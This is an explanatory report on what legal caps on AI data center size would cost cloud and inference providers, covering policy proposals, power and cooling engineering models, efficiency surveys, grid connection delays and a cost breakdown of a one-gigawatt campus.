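# The Economic Costs of Limiting the Size of AI Data Centers for Cloud and Inference Providers

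## What a site limit restricts and where its costs arise

An AI data center is one or more buildings full of specialised chips that train and run artificial intelligence models. Some of the largest now draw hundreds of megawatts (MW) of power, and companies have announced sites on the scale of a gigawatt (GW, or 1,000 MW), according to *Speed-to-Power Dominates Energy Costs for AI Data Centers* (Newkirk, Gerber and colleagues, 2026). Some proposals for governing AI would limit how much computing capacity one site may hold, because the biggest training runs tend to happen at a few very large sites.

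A facility cap is a legal limit on how much computing capacity one site may hold, measured in chips, computing speed or electrical power. Hyperscalers and inference providers have the most to lose. Hyperscalers, such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google, run very large data centers and rent out computing, while inference providers run trained models and sell the output. There seems to be no published estimate of what an international limit of this kind would cost, so any estimate has to draw on engineering models, measurements of AI serving, project records and company accounts.

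### What a campus contains and what it sells

The basic machine on a campus is the node, a server that usually holds eight AI chips plus ordinary processors, memory and networking gear. A node with eight of Nvidia's H100 chips draws up to 8.5 kilowatts (kW). Nodes sit in racks, and racks fill data halls. In one design that Newkirk and colleagues model, a hall draws about 30 MW and is made up of blocks of about 2 MW each. Power comes from the grid or from a plant on the site, crosses the campus at medium voltage (34,500 volts in their conventional layout), and drops to 480 volts at the halls. The rest of the equipment is mostly cooling systems, batteries and diesel generators for outages. Engineers measure a site's power overhead by its power usage effectiveness (PUE), which is total site power divided by the power that reaches the computers. The ideal PUE is 1.0.

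Much of a large campus is the same hall built many times, which suggests that some of the savings from size stop increasing well before a gigawatt. Other costs, such as the substation, grid connection and security staff, do fall per chip as a site grows.

The chips do two kinds of work, training and inference. Training adjusts a model's parameters, its internal numbers, using huge datasets. A large run can last months, with each node drawing an average of 70 to 80% of its rated maximum power, and the chips must exchange results throughout. Inference means running the finished model to answer queries. One query needs only a serving unit, the group of chips that holds one copy of the model. Inference should therefore split across sites much more easily than training, which is why some people would exempt inference-only sites from a cap.

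Inference has two stages. In the first, called prefill, the model reads the prompt. It can process all the prompt's tokens (short words or parts of words) at once, so the chips' arithmetic speed usually limits how fast prefill runs. Prefill accounts for much of the wait before the answer begins. In the second stage, called decoding, the model writes its answer one token at a time, and the chips have to read the model's parameters from memory again for each new token. Doing this for a single user would leave most of the arithmetic capacity idle, so providers batch many users' requests and read the parameters once for the whole batch. Low-cost decoding therefore requires enough chips to hold both the model and the users' conversations in memory. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so a model with a trillion parameters, at one byte each, needs at least 13 H100s for the parameters alone.

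A cloud company buys chips, houses and powers them, and rents them out by the hour or under multi-year contracts. It has paid or committed most of the money before it has customers, so its profit depends on keeping the chips busy. An inference provider owns its chips or rents them from a cloud company, and it usually charges per token. Its computing cost per token is the hourly cost of a chip divided by the number of tokens the chip produces in that hour. If a provider rents a chip for $2 an hour and gets 1,000 tokens a second out of it, a million tokens cost about 56 cents. A facility cap could raise that figure by increasing the hourly chip cost, or by reducing the number of tokens per second if the site became too small for an efficient serving unit.

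### Facility caps and the rules that resemble them

A pure facility cap leaves a company free to own as many sites as it likes. The law does have to define a site, though, and that is harder than it sounds, since a company could put ten nominally separate data centers on ten neighbouring plots. It also has to settle what happens to sites that already exceed the limit. (Exempting them is called grandfathering.)

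The best-known American proposal is a moratorium that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez announced on March 25, 2026. Summaries such as the law firm Troutman's *Policymakers Consider Temporary Pause on AI Data Center Construction* (2026) give its threshold as 20 MW, but the text of the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* is broader. It covers any site used to develop or operate AI models "at scale", a phrase it does not define or tie to a power figure. It separately covers sites with a peak load above 20 MW that either can deliver 20 kW or more to a single rack or use liquid cooling. A 5 MW site that serves a popular chatbot might well fall under the first test. The bill forbids building or upgrading any covered site until Congress passes a list of safeguards and expressly ends the moratorium.

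The bill also covers a campus split across ten neighbouring plots, because it treats "contiguous, adjacent, or otherwise connected sites" under common ownership or control as one data center. On a broad reading, "otherwise connected" could include two campuses in different counties linked by a fibre cable. A facility cap with that wording would be far more expensive than one that counted each fenced site separately, because companies could no longer get under the limit by splitting a campus.

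*Ocasio-Cortez and Sanders push bill to impose AI data center moratorium*, an Associated Press story published by PBS, described the bill as unlikely to advance in either chamber. Ocasio-Cortez introduced the House version in June. A moratorium leaves existing sites running. ControlAI, a group that campaigns to prohibit superintelligence, objects in *Datacenter Bans or AI Deregulation?* that those sites can run ever stronger models as algorithms improve.

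Some moratoriums work much like caps. *New York freezes new data centres for a year* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the state's one-year halt of July 2026 applies to new data centers that draw 50 MW or more. While it lasts, the halt works much like a 50 MW facility cap on new sites. The Sanders bill works differently because, under its first test, no size is clearly safe to build.

A limit on national capacity restricts a country's total capacity but not where it is placed. The United States government issued such a limit for other countries in January 2025 as part of an export rule, then announced in May that it would withdraw the rule. The rule sorted countries into tiers and strictly capped chip imports for the middle tier, according to *The AI Diffusion Framework* by CSIS, a Washington think tank. The law firm Perkins Coie puts the quota at roughly 50,000 high-end chips per country. A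 government could have allowed all 50,000 in one building, where they would have needed about 65 MW.

Other proposals restrict the connections between chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) gives the example of 128 chips with fast connections to one another and a very slow connection to everything else. The slow connection can carry the text that goes in and out during inference, but not the much larger updates that chips exchange during training. A site could hold thousands of such groups. Scher and Thiergart prefer to track chips and doubt that data centers are the right thing to track, because advances in distributed training will let many sites act as one.

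The chapter *How to not build AGI* in *Keep the Future Human*, an online essay against building human-level general AI, proposes capping the computing behind any one AI model's output rather than the size of a site. Its speed limit is 10²⁰ operations a second. An H100 performs 989 trillion a second at 16-bit precision, so the limit corresponds to about 100,000 H100s running at full speed. One site could host several models running at that limit.

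Other thresholds require the owner of any site above them to register it and accept monitoring. The lowest threshold in this debate is of this type, though it is easy to mistake for a cap. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty with a threshold of 16 H100-equivalents. An H100-equivalent is the computing capacity of one H100 chip, a unit used to compare sites with different hardware. Any larger set of chips that share a location or are connected by fast links would have to be in a declared facility that inspectors can visit and monitor. The treaty was drafted for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that expects superhuman AI to cause human extinction unless governments stop its development.

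The 16-chip threshold triggers monitoring but does not ban larger sites. It is a ceiling only for owners who refuse monitoring. Large data centers may stay where they are, in private hands, and keep running existing models. The treaty pushes toward bigger sites because inspectors want fewer places to watch. Governments would have to consolidate their countries' chips on request, and the owner of a small cluster might have to move it into a larger data center and use it remotely. The treaty would still cost the industry a great deal because it bans training runs above 10²⁴ operations, which is less than it took to train DeepSeek-V3 in 2024. That cost comes from limiting training, and companies would bear it whatever the size of their sites.

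| Proposal | Threshold | Legal effect |
|---|---|---|
| Draft treaty, Scher and colleagues | More than 16 H100-equivalents | Chips must stand in a declared, monitored facility; no upper limit on its size |
| Moratorium bill, U.S. Senate | Any site used for AI "at scale"; or above 20 MW with racks of 20 kW or more, or liquid cooling | No construction or upgrading until Congress passes safeguards |
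| Export rule of January 2025, as Perkins Coie describe it | About 50,000 high-end chips per country | Limit on a country's imports; free choice of sites |
| Link limit, Scher and Thiergart | 128 chips, as an example | Fast links only within each group; any number of groups per site |
| Per-model cap, Keep the Future Human | 10²⁰ operations a second and 10²⁷ in total | Ceiling on the computing behind one model's output |

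None of these five is strictly a facility cap, so anyone estimating a cap's cost has to choose the size limits themselves.

### Five sizes, from two servers to a gigawatt

Laws and proposals set limits in both chips and megawatts, so comparing them requires a conversion. Newkirk and colleagues calculate that a site with 100,000 H100s has a design load (the peak power it must be built to handle, including cooling) of about 131 MW, or 1.31 kW per chip. The chip's share of its node's power accounts for 1.06 kW. The rest is cooling and other overhead on a hot day (a PUE of about 1.17, inferred from these figures) and a 5% safety margin. Average draw is lower, but a permit or grid connection has to cover the peak.

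| Cap | H100-equivalents | Sites needed for 1 GW in total | Rough picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 chips (0.02 MW) | 16 | about 48,000 | Two servers |
| 5 MW | 3,800 | 200 | A fraction of one hall |
| 50 MW | 38,000 | 20 | One or two halls |
| 200 MW | 153,000 | 5 | A large campus of several halls |
| 1 GW | 763,000 | 1 | One of the announced gigawatt projects |

The smallest cap, 16 H100-equivalents, differs from the others because a true cap at that level would ban the standard unit in which Nvidia sells some of its hardware. Scher and colleagues list Nvidia's GB200 NVL72, a single rack of 72 newer chips, among the systems that exceed it.

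How much computing a cap allows over time also depends on its unit. Newer chips do more computing per watt, so a cap in megawatts would allow more computing each year. A cap in H100-equivalents would keep the allowed computing fixed, and the largest permitted data center would need less power as chips improved.

### Higher unit costs, later delivery and computing never built

The cost of a facility cap should be measured against the same total capacity built on larger sites. Comparing a capped industry with one that has far more chips would mix the cost of splitting sites with the cost of having less computing, which can easily be much larger.

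A cap can cost a company money because each unit of computing becomes more expensive, because the computing arrives later, or because the company never builds some of it. Suppose that a company would have K₀ chips without the cap and has K₁ with it. Each chip costs u₀ a year to own and run without the cap and u₁ with it, and earns p a year in either case. The period in question is T years, and the cap delays the start by d years. Then the lost profit is

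K₁(u₁ − u₀)(T − d) + K₁(p − u₀)d + (K₀ − K₁)(p − u₀)T

where the terms stand, in order, for higher unit cost, delay and missing capacity. Some made-up numbers give a feel for the sizes. Take a gigawatt of H100s over five years, with a chip-hour that sells for $2.00 and costs $1.50. The company makes about $16.7 billion if nothing interferes. A 5% rise in unit cost takes away $2.5 billion of that. A delay of six months takes $1.7 billion, and leaving a fifth of the chips unbuilt takes $3.3 billion. The delay figure assumes that the company can postpone its spending too. If it has already bought the chips and they sit in a warehouse losing value, the loss could be up to four times as large.

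Unit costs rise if a smaller site has to spread its grid connection, cooling plant and staff over fewer chips. The effect on total cost is limited because the chips cost the same at any site. Scher and colleagues put the price of 16 H100s at about $500,000 in 2025, so a gigawatt of them would cost roughly $24 billion. Even a large percentage increase in the cost of the building and its power supply would raise the total cost by a much smaller percentage.

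Newkirk and colleagues compare ways to power a site by adding the value of the computing lost during construction to the ordinary cost of energy. Solar panels and batteries on a direct-current network are rarely the cheapest option on energy cost alone. When lost computing is included, they are the cheapest in 85% of the US locations modelled, or 55% if gas plants can be ready sooner. If delay matters that much, a cap's effect on construction times could outweigh its effect on unit cost. It is unclear whether a cap would lengthen or shorten the wait. Twenty sites of 50 MW need twenty permits and twenty grid connections, and waits for a connection exceed five years in some regions. But each site needs less power from its local grid, and the company can pursue all twenty at once.

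Some projects are abandoned. In Oldham County, Kentucky, officials imposed an indefinite halt that also covered applications already filed, and the developer of a planned 100 MW data center dropped its plans there, according to Troutman. The same source cites a New York Times count of at least $156 billion in American projects that were blocked or delayed amid local opposition in 2025. That total combines projects with very different losses. A developer loses some months of profit if a project is postponed, but if it abandons the project, it loses all the profit unless it builds somewhere else.

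Whether the developer can build somewhere else is what separates a cap that leaves total capacity free from one that lowers it. With the total free, a company can always respond by building more sites, so the cost of that workaround puts an upper bound on its loss, and the missing-capacity term can be zero. A national quota or a broad moratorium offers no workaround. Computing then becomes scarce and its price rises, so the owners of existing data centers may even come out ahead while their customers and would-be competitors pay. The formula above misses this because it holds the price p fixed. (A cap that raised every provider's unit cost would push up p too, and part of the bill would pass to users.)

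A low enough cap on site size also limits total capacity, even if the law sets no limit on the total. A cloud company could replace a one-gigawatt campus with five 200 MW sites through better planning. If each site could hold only two servers, however, the company would need 48,000 sites, each with power, cooling, fast network links and someone to replace broken parts. It probably could not do this at a price its customers would pay, so most of the gigawatt would not be built.

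## Engineering models of power and cooling at different site sizes

If a cap splits a campus, its owner has to buy a larger number of smaller power and cooling systems. Newkirk and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University and the University of California, Berkeley, have built a detailed public model of the cost of power at AI sites of different sizes. They did not design it to study caps, and it prices one site at a time, but they find that site size has a large effect on the cost of gas power and almost none on the cost of solar.

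### How the model works

The model starts from a number of chips and a location. Each node of eight H100s draws 7.3 kW on average and runs day and night all year, with random variation of up to 8%. The model then adds cooling hour by hour. It takes the temperature and humidity for each hour of a typical year, looks up the PUE of six cooling designs in those conditions, and gives the site whichever design has the lowest average. The power supply has to cover the peak:

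design load = number of nodes × 8.5 kW × PUE in hot weather × 1.05

The hot-weather PUE is the level that the site exceeds in only 1% of hours. In this formula, load is proportional to the number of chips, so any economies of scale in the results come from the power supply.

The model assumes a flat load, which describes training. Demand for inference rises and falls over the day, so an inference site would spread the fixed cost of its power plant over fewer kilowatt-hours (kWh), and its power would probably cost more than the model indicates. The model also uses the H100, which is now an old chip. This matters less for comparing site sizes, because a newer chip changes how many chips fit into a megawatt but not what the megawatt costs.

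Newkirk and colleagues model four power sources at 4,317 locations across the continental United States: a grid connection, on-site gas turbines with diesel backup, and two versions of solar panels with batteries. One solar version distributes alternating current (AC), as ordinary sites do, and the other distributes direct current (DC), which avoids some conversion losses and equipment. Each on-site system must carry the full load in at least 99% of hours. They compare the sources by levelized cost of energy, which is the lifetime cost of a power source divided by the energy it delivers, with both discounted to the present (here at 7% a year).

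A solar site needs far more panel and battery capacity than its load because it has to keep running through the longest cloudy spell of the year. For 50,000 chips in southern California, with a design load of 65 MW, the modeled site has 447 MW of panels and 264 MW of batteries. Sunshine over the worst five days predicts the cost much better than the yearly total does.

Gas is harder to model because turbines come only in fixed sizes. The researchers use 16 real turbines, from 5.8 to 571 MW. Seven are aeroderivative turbines, adapted from jet engines, which are small and flexible but waste more fuel. Four are mid-sized industrial F-class turbines, and the other five are large H-class turbines, which turn up to 44% of the fuel's energy into electricity on their own. The F- and H-class turbines can also run in combined cycle, where their exhaust heat makes steam for a second turbine and efficiency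 can approach 60%.

For each site, the software tries every allowed combination of turbine model, number of units and cycle, and picks the cheapest. A plant must use a single turbine model, meet peak demand in hot weather, and run at 30 to 90% of its capacity on average. It also has enough backup diesel generators to power the whole site, plus one spare.

### Gas power gets cheaper with size and solar does not

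At a site in eastern Colorado, the cost of on-site gas power falls by about $0.15 per kWh as the design load grows from 1 to 320 MW. Plants of 10 to 20 MW produce power at $0.25 to $0.30 per kWh. The cost curve is jagged because the cheapest plant uses different turbines at different loads.

The cost of solar with batteries varies by only about $0.002 per kWh over the same range, because a larger solar farm is mostly more of the same panels and battery containers. A site of one or two megawatts can put everything on a single low-voltage circuit, which cuts the cost by a median of 2.4% for DC systems and 3.7% for AC.

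Newkirk and colleagues estimate that gas and DC solar cost the same at about 30 MW in this Colorado case. Their own tables for the southeast of the state don't fit that estimate very well, because they list DC solar at $0.288 per kWh and gas for 24,000 chips, or about 31 MW, at only $0.208. Based on those figures, the costs would be equal somewhere between 10 and 20 MW. With either estimate, gas would be cheaper than solar at this site under a 50 MW cap, but probably not under a 5 MW cap.

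The same tables give $0.173 for gas at 100,000 chips (131 MW) and $0.143 at 500,000 chips (655 MW). Interpolating between these figures, and extrapolating slightly beyond them, gives rough values for the five cap sizes.

| Cap | On-site gas, per kWh | DC solar with batteries, per kWh |
|---|---|---|
| 16 chips (0.02 MW) | No turbine this small in the model | No battery unit this small in the model |
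| 5 MW | about $0.30 | $0.29 |
| 50 MW | about $0.20 | $0.29 |
| 200 MW | about $0.165 | $0.29 |
| 1 GW | $0.14 or slightly less | $0.29 |

An H100 with its cooling uses roughly 1 kWh an hour, so even shrinking a site from a gigawatt to 5 MW adds only about 16 cents to the hourly cost of a chip that rents for $2.40 an hour. This increase applies only to companies that generate their own power from gas. In the model, a grid-connected site in Colorado pays an industrial rate of 7.75 cents per kWh, whatever its size.

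Size also affects how exposed a site is to the price of gas. In a test across US climate zones, plants for sites of about 20 and 100 MW almost always used simple-cycle aeroderivative turbines. Combined cycle was the cheapest choice only at about 180 MW and where gas is expensive. A company under a 50 MW cap would therefore burn more fuel per kWh, and a rise in gas prices would increase its costs more. The effect is modest, though. With historical swings in gas prices, the lifetime cost of power varies over a range of about 1.4 cents per kWh at 10,000 chips and 0.8 cents at 300,000.

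The model probably overstates what solar power would cost a company with many sites, because it requires each site to get through its worst cloudy week on its own. A company with twenty sites in different regions could move some of its inference from cloudy sites to sunny ones and buy fewer batteries for each. Newkirk and colleagues leave the comparison between one large site and several smaller ones to future work.

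### The scaling rule and where it breaks

The model has reference prices for only a few gas plants, such as a 211 MW aeroderivative plant at $1,510 per kilowatt. To price other sizes, it uses a rule of thumb from process engineering that goes back to the "six-tenths rule":

capital cost = reference cost × (plant size ÷ reference size)^0.67 × complexity factor

Fixed operating cost follows the same rule with an exponent of 0.80. Doubling a plant's size would double its cost if the exponent were 1, but at 0.67 the cost is only about 1.6 times as much, because a bigger machine needs less steel, pipework and labour per megawatt.

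Suppose a cap forces a company to replace one gas plant with five plants a fifth of its size. Each small plant costs 0.2^0.67, or about 34%, as much as the large one, so building five raises the capital cost per megawatt by about 70%. The same calculation with the 0.80 exponent gives a 38% rise in fixed operating cost. Fuel costs need a separate estimate because they depend on turbine efficiency.

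The tables for Colorado include this case, because 100,000 chips are a fifth of 500,000. The price of gas power there is 21% higher at the smaller size. Newkirk and colleagues also report how the price changes when each input changes by a fixed amount, so one can calculate how much of the price is capital and how much is fuel. Capital comes to about 4.2 cents per kWh at 655 MW and 6.5 cents at 131 MW, a rise of 55%, which is reasonably close to the rule.

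From 131 to 31 MW, the model's capital cost per kWh falls slightly, to 5.8 cents, whereas the rule predicts a 60% rise in capital cost per megawatt. The price still rises, mainly because fuel goes from 6.7 to 8.8 cents per kWh. The smaller site uses a simple turbine that is cheap to build but burns more fuel per kWh. The rule applies only when the kind of plant stays the same, and a cap may well change what kind of plant a site uses.

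The rule gives unrealistic prices when applied to very small sites. For the 21 kW that 16 chips need, a gas turbine would cost about $32,000 per kilowatt under the rule. The library has no turbine that small, and the owner would have no reason to buy one, since the model's diesel generators cost $800 per kilowatt.

There are problems at the upper end too. The largest turbine in the library gives about 770 MW in combined cycle, so a gigawatt site needs at least two, and from there a plant grows mostly by adding machines. This is what the complexity factor is for. It is 1.0 for one or two turbines, 1.3 for three or four, and 1.8 for more. If the original large plant consisted of five identical turbines, the factor of 1.8 would wipe out the whole saving. The plant would cost about 6% *more* per megawatt than five separate plants with one turbine each. The 70% penalty applies only if the large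 plant would have had one or two big machines. (Five capped sites could also share one big plant through the grid or private cables, as long as the law did not then count them as a single site.)

### Why speed outweighs the price of energy

The paper's main contribution is its speed-adjusted cost, which counts computing lost during construction as part of the cost of power:

speed-adjusted cost = (building + running + idle chips) ÷ energy delivered

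Each term is a sum over the life of the site, with later years discounted. The cost of idle chips is the number of chips multiplied by the hours of waiting and by $2.40, the hourly rental price of an H100 in May 2025. In the model, solar with batteries takes two years to build and gas takes about four, because a new turbine takes three years to arrive. A grid connection takes between 2.5 and 4.75 years, depending on the state.

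The cost of waiting dominates because an idle chip loses $2.40 an hour, while a working one uses perhaps 10 or 20 cents of electricity. A year of delay costs about $21,000 per chip, whereas saving 10 cents per kWh for 25 years is worth about $10,000 per chip today at the 7% discount rate. A company should therefore accept much more expensive power if it arrives a year sooner.

In southeastern Colorado, the speed-adjusted cost of gas power is $1.19 per kWh at 24,000 chips, $1.26 at 100,000 and $1.23 at 500,000. The speed adjustment removes the cost advantage of larger plants. The smallest plant is slightly cheaper, probably because simple turbines take a little less time to build than combined-cycle plants. The entire saving from building a 655 MW gas plant instead of a 31 MW one equals the cost of about four months of idle chips. DC solar costs $0.73 per kWh at 100,000 chips.

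The $2.40 is revenue, not profit, and the formula leaves out the chip costs that a company saves while it waits if it hasn't yet bought its chips. This matters because the choice between solar and the grid is sensitive to the value of a chip-hour. At the median location, the two cost the same if a chip-hour is worth $1.61. If the company loses only a profit margin of, say, 50 cents, the grid is cheaper in most of the country. Newkirk and colleagues argue that their figure is more likely too low, since a firm training its best models values computing above the market rate. That seems right for a few leading developers, but less obviously so for a company that rents out chips at the market price.

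The other reason is that developers have rarely chosen renewables. BloombergNEF's *Powering the Data Center Boom* (2026) agrees that early power brings "huge financial rewards" and that grid delays have pushed developers to plan their own plants, but those plants burn gas. BloombergNEF attributes the extremely limited role of renewables to the land they need and the difficulty of running them on demand. The model assumes that companies can always get the land. At the ratio of the southern California example, a gigawatt site would need almost 45 square miles of panels and a 5 MW site about 140 acres, so a cap would make solar more practical in that respect. The model also leaves out reciprocating engines and fuel cells, which come in small units. If companies can get those sooner than large turbines, the real penalty for small gas-powered sites is lower than the Colorado curve suggests.

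The point about speed still holds, but the model can't be used to determine whether a cap would speed things up or slow them down, because its waiting times don't depend on site size. In the model, a 5 MW site and a gigawatt site in the same state wait equally long for a grid connection. If the actual wait varies with size by even half a year, that would matter more than everything in the table above.

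### Cooling and the measured efficiency of large sites

Chips turn almost all the electricity they use into heat. Future AI servers will require liquid loops, which carry this heat away through cold plates on the chips and pass it to the building's water circuit. Each rack has its own pipes and each row or hall has its own pumps, so a hall in a 50 MW site needs the same plumbing as a hall in a 1 GW site.

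Free cooling removes heat from the building using outside air, or water cooled by outside air, whenever the weather is cold enough. How well it works depends mostly on the climate. In the data behind the Newkirk model, sites with free cooling have PUEs from 1.05 to 1.4, depending on conditions.

Chillers, which are large refrigeration machines, provide the rest of the cooling, and here size does help. Big chillers generally use less electricity for the same amount of cooling, and spare machines cost less per chip at a large site. Suppose each chiller serves 2.5 MW of load and every site keeps one in reserve. A 5 MW site then buys three chillers to use two, which is 50% extra, while a 50 MW site buys 21 to use 20, which is 5% extra. At 200 MW the extra is about 1%, so most of the saving is achieved by 50 MW. The same applies to backup generators. At the model's price of $800 per kilowatt,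 one spare 2.5 MW diesel generator would cost about $520 per chip at a 5 MW site and $52 at a 50 MW site, compared with a chip price of around $31,000.

Measured PUE improves with site size. The Uptime Institute, which certifies data centers, asks operators in an annual survey for the PUE of their largest site. *Mapping PUE trends by data center region, age and size* (Dietrich and Donnellan, 2025) found that 37% of sites below 1 MW had a PUE under 1.5, compared with 67% of sites above 20 MW. Uptime Institute's *The growing PUE advantage of larger data centers* (2026) reports an average PUE of 1.52 when every site counts equally and 1.36 when sites are weighted by capacity. Operators of new large facilities routinely report 1.3 or lower.

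The difference can't all be attributed to size, because small sites also tend to be old, and age seems to matter about as much. Dietrich and Donnellan found that roughly two-thirds of North American and European sites up to ten years old had a PUE below 1.5. The share was about half for sites between 11 and 20 years old, and a third for older sites worldwide. They break down size and age separately by region, but not together, so their figures can't be used to compare new small sites with new large ones.

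Region matters even more. In China, 78% of sites have a PUE below 1.5, compared with only 27% in Latin America, the Middle East and Africa. Hot climates explain only part of this difference. Some sites in the Middle East run below 1.3, so skill and design can evidently offset much of the effect of heat. *Is PUE Dead?* (2025), by the large data center operator Equinix, describes a site whose PUE fell significantly over two years, which the company credits to improvements in efficiency. *Reviewing fleet average onsite water and infrastructure energy efficiency* compares the published figures of the top twenty operators and attributes the differences between them to operating practices, facility design, the mix of sites and past choices of technology.

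If a company had to build twenty 50 MW sites instead of one gigawatt campus, all twenty would be new, and they could have the same climate and designers as the campus. Most of the causes of the survey's gap would then be absent, and 50 MW is already well inside the survey's top size class. There is therefore little reason to expect a measurable loss of efficiency at 50 MW and above.

A 5 MW site might use power less efficiently than a large one. If it ran at a PUE of 1.4 and the large site at 1.2, each H100 would need about 0.18 kW more, which costs a little over a cent an hour at typical American grid rates. A cap set in megawatts makes the disadvantage somewhat larger, because power used for cooling counts toward the cap. With a hot-weather PUE of 1.5, instead of the 1.17 implied by the standard conversion from megawatts to H100s, a 5 MW site would hold about 3,000 H100s instead of 3,800.

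Staffing may be the more serious problem for small sites. Dietrich and Donnellan attribute part of the large sites' advantage to bigger and more skilled operations teams, and a 5 MW site can't easily pay for its own specialists. More than half of the operators in Uptime Institute's *Global Data Center Survey 2026* (2026) reported difficulty finding qualified candidates. A hyperscaler could share one team among several nearby sites, but this would be harder with 200 sites across a continent.

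### Whether smaller sites connect to the grid sooner

A small site should get a grid connection sooner than a large one because it needs less new equipment. A local substation may have 5 or 10 MW to spare, in which case the utility needs to add little more than a cable and some switchgear. A load of several hundred megawatts usually needs its own substation on a high-voltage line. It may also need new lines and power plants farther away, and the utility has to study all of that first.

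The data on waiting times don't test this. Newkirk and colleagues use data from power plants because they found no systematic records for large customers. The figures are each regional grid's median time from first request to operation for projects completed between 2018 and 2023. They vary widely by region, from 2.5 years in New England to 4.5 years in New York, for example. Both places get little sun, but the grid is the best choice in Maine and solar is the best choice in upstate New York, mainly because of the difference in waiting times.

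Grid operators gained most of their experience with smaller data centers when connecting them was easier. *Environmental and Economic Implications of Artificial Intelligence Data Centers in the United States* (Bolaños-Zuñiga and Lamadrid, 2026) reports that most existing data centers are below 100 MW, and that historically the majority needed 1 or 2 MW or less. New connection requests generally exceed 100 MW. Uptime Institute's *Data Center Capacity Growth Trends* (2026) reports that the share of surveyed sites with at least 30 MW of computing capacity doubled in three years, to 24%, so about three-quarters are still smaller than that. Utilities know how to serve these smaller sites, but they haven't connected hundreds of them for AI at once, which a low cap would require them to do.

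The closest thing to a test is a project by the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), which does research for the power industry, with the chipmaker Nvidia, the warehouse owner Prologis and the data center builder InfraPartners. In February 2026, EPRI announced that the group would study inference-only data centers of 5 to 20 MW, located at or near substations with spare capacity so that they could start up quickly. IEEE Spectrum's *Grid flexibility and distributed inference data centers* describes a pilot fleet of roughly 25 sites at five American utilities, with construction to begin in late 2026. The approach avoids the queues that large data centers face, which can last a decade. It also uses generating capacity that is idle except at peak demand, around 47% of the American total.

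A substation that has spare capacity most of the time may have none on the hottest afternoon of the year. When that happens, the plan is to send queries to another site. Nvidia and EPRI estimate that this would be necessary about 0.1% of the time, according to AI Nexus Daily's *Your Next AI Query May Travel Where the Power Is* (2026). That is about nine hours a year, which hardly matters for revenue. But the estimate is a forecast by the project's sponsors, and it depends on local demand. The summary of EPRI's podcast episode *Micro Data Centers and the Evolution of AI Infrastructure* mentions a need to better understand the load profiles of such sites. Construction is only about to start, so there are no operating results yet.

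The fleet would also be small. Twenty-five sites of 5 to 20 MW total 125 to 500 MW, at most half the capacity of a one-gigawatt campus. Replacing one such campus would take 50 to 200 suitable substations, and replacing all the announced ones would take thousands, including worse locations once the best were used.

Newkirk and colleagues' model also leaves out the cost of connecting a site to the grid, including substations, transformers and new lines. They charge grid sites only the ordinary industrial rate for electricity. Connection costs vary so much with the voltage, the distance to the line and who pays that a single price for each site size would not mean much. To indicate how much a connection could cost before it mattered, the table shows 1% of the total price of the chips at each cap size, assuming about $31,000 per H100.

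| Cap | Likely connection | 1% of the price of the chips |
|---|---|---|
| 16 chips | Ordinary building supply | $5,000 |
| 5 MW | Spare capacity at an existing substation | $1.2 million |
| 50 MW | Usually a substation of its own | $12 million |
| 200 MW | A substation on a high-voltage line | $48 million |
| 1 GW | Several substations, often new lines | $240 million |

If a new substation cost $20 million, it would add less than 2% to the price of the chips at a 50 MW site but 17% at a 5 MW site. A 5 MW cap is therefore tolerable mainly where a substation already exists, and the number of such places limits how much a company could build. At 50 MW, the company can afford its own substation but probably has to wait in much the same queue as everyone else.

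A cap near 20 MW would push companies toward small sites, which may connect sooner, but they are already free to build those. If a small site really got power three years before a large one, its speed-adjusted cost would be far lower, and a company could save money by choosing it today. Yet most new requests are still for more than 100 MW. Either companies need large sites for training, or spare substation capacity is too scarce and scattered to be worth pursuing, or they have been slow to notice the opportunity. The EPRI project gives some support to the last explanation in the case of inference. A cap could at most shorten the queue by removing the largest requests, and any gain would have to be weighed against the much larger number of small requests.

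## The cost of splitting a one-gigawatt campus

Power and cooling are only part of what a data center costs. One can estimate how a cap would change the total cost by dividing the yearly cost of a one-gigawatt campus into items and working out how much each would rise if the same chips were spread across 5 sites of 200 MW, 20 of 50 MW or 200 of 5 MW. Published models supply the figures for the single campus. Most of the figures for the cost of splitting it are assumptions, and the tables mark which ones are.

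### What a chip-hour costs on one campus

The research group Epoch AI models a typical American data center with 1 GW of computing equipment, all of it Nvidia GB200 NVL72 racks running on grid power. It costs $8.5 billion a year, or $8.5 million per megawatt. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts the up-front cost at $38 billion, the running cost at $0.9 billion a year, and servers at 60% of the total cost of ownership.

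To combine purchases with yearly bills, Epoch AI multiplies each purchase by a capital recovery factor. This is the share of the price that the owner has to earn back each year, given how long the equipment lasts and what capital costs. The factor is 0.24 for servers and networking and 0.13 for the facility. If the owner spends I billion dollars on computing equipment and the rest of the $38 billion on the site, then

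0.24 × I + 0.13 × (38 − I) + 0.9 = 8.5

so I is about $24 billion, which leaves about $14 billion for the site. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) also has $14 billion for everything except computing equipment, though it has $30 billion for the equipment.

Epoch AI's other inputs give an electricity cost of $0.59 billion a year. A gigawatt of equipment at 71% average load and a PUE of 1.14 uses about 7.1 billion kWh a year, and each kWh costs 8.34 cents.

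| Item | Yearly cost | Share | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Servers | $5.1 billion | 60% | Sourced (Epoch AI) |
| Networking inside the site | $0.7 billion | 8% | Calculated from Epoch AI |
| Building, cooling and electrical plant | $1.8 billion | 21% | Calculated from Epoch AI |
| Electricity | $0.6 billion | 7% | Calculated from Epoch AI |
| Staff, maintenance, taxes, land and water | $0.3 billion | 4% | Calculated from Epoch AI |

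Staff account for $0.1 to $0.2 billion of the last item, according to *The Cost and Network Limits of Space-Based AI Compute* (van Berkel, 2026). None of these sources lists security separately.

A current rack draws 120 kW, according to Van Berkel. At 72 chips per rack, the campus has about 600,000 chips, and each costs about $14,200 a year, or $1.62 an hour. If customers pay for 70% of the hours, the provider has to charge $2.31 per chip-hour to cover this cost.

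*Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (2026) estimates capital costs at $4.5 million per rack, or $37.5 billion for the campus, which is almost the same as Epoch AI's figure. Its estimate of running costs is higher, at $190,000 a year per rack, or about $1.6 billion a year for the campus.

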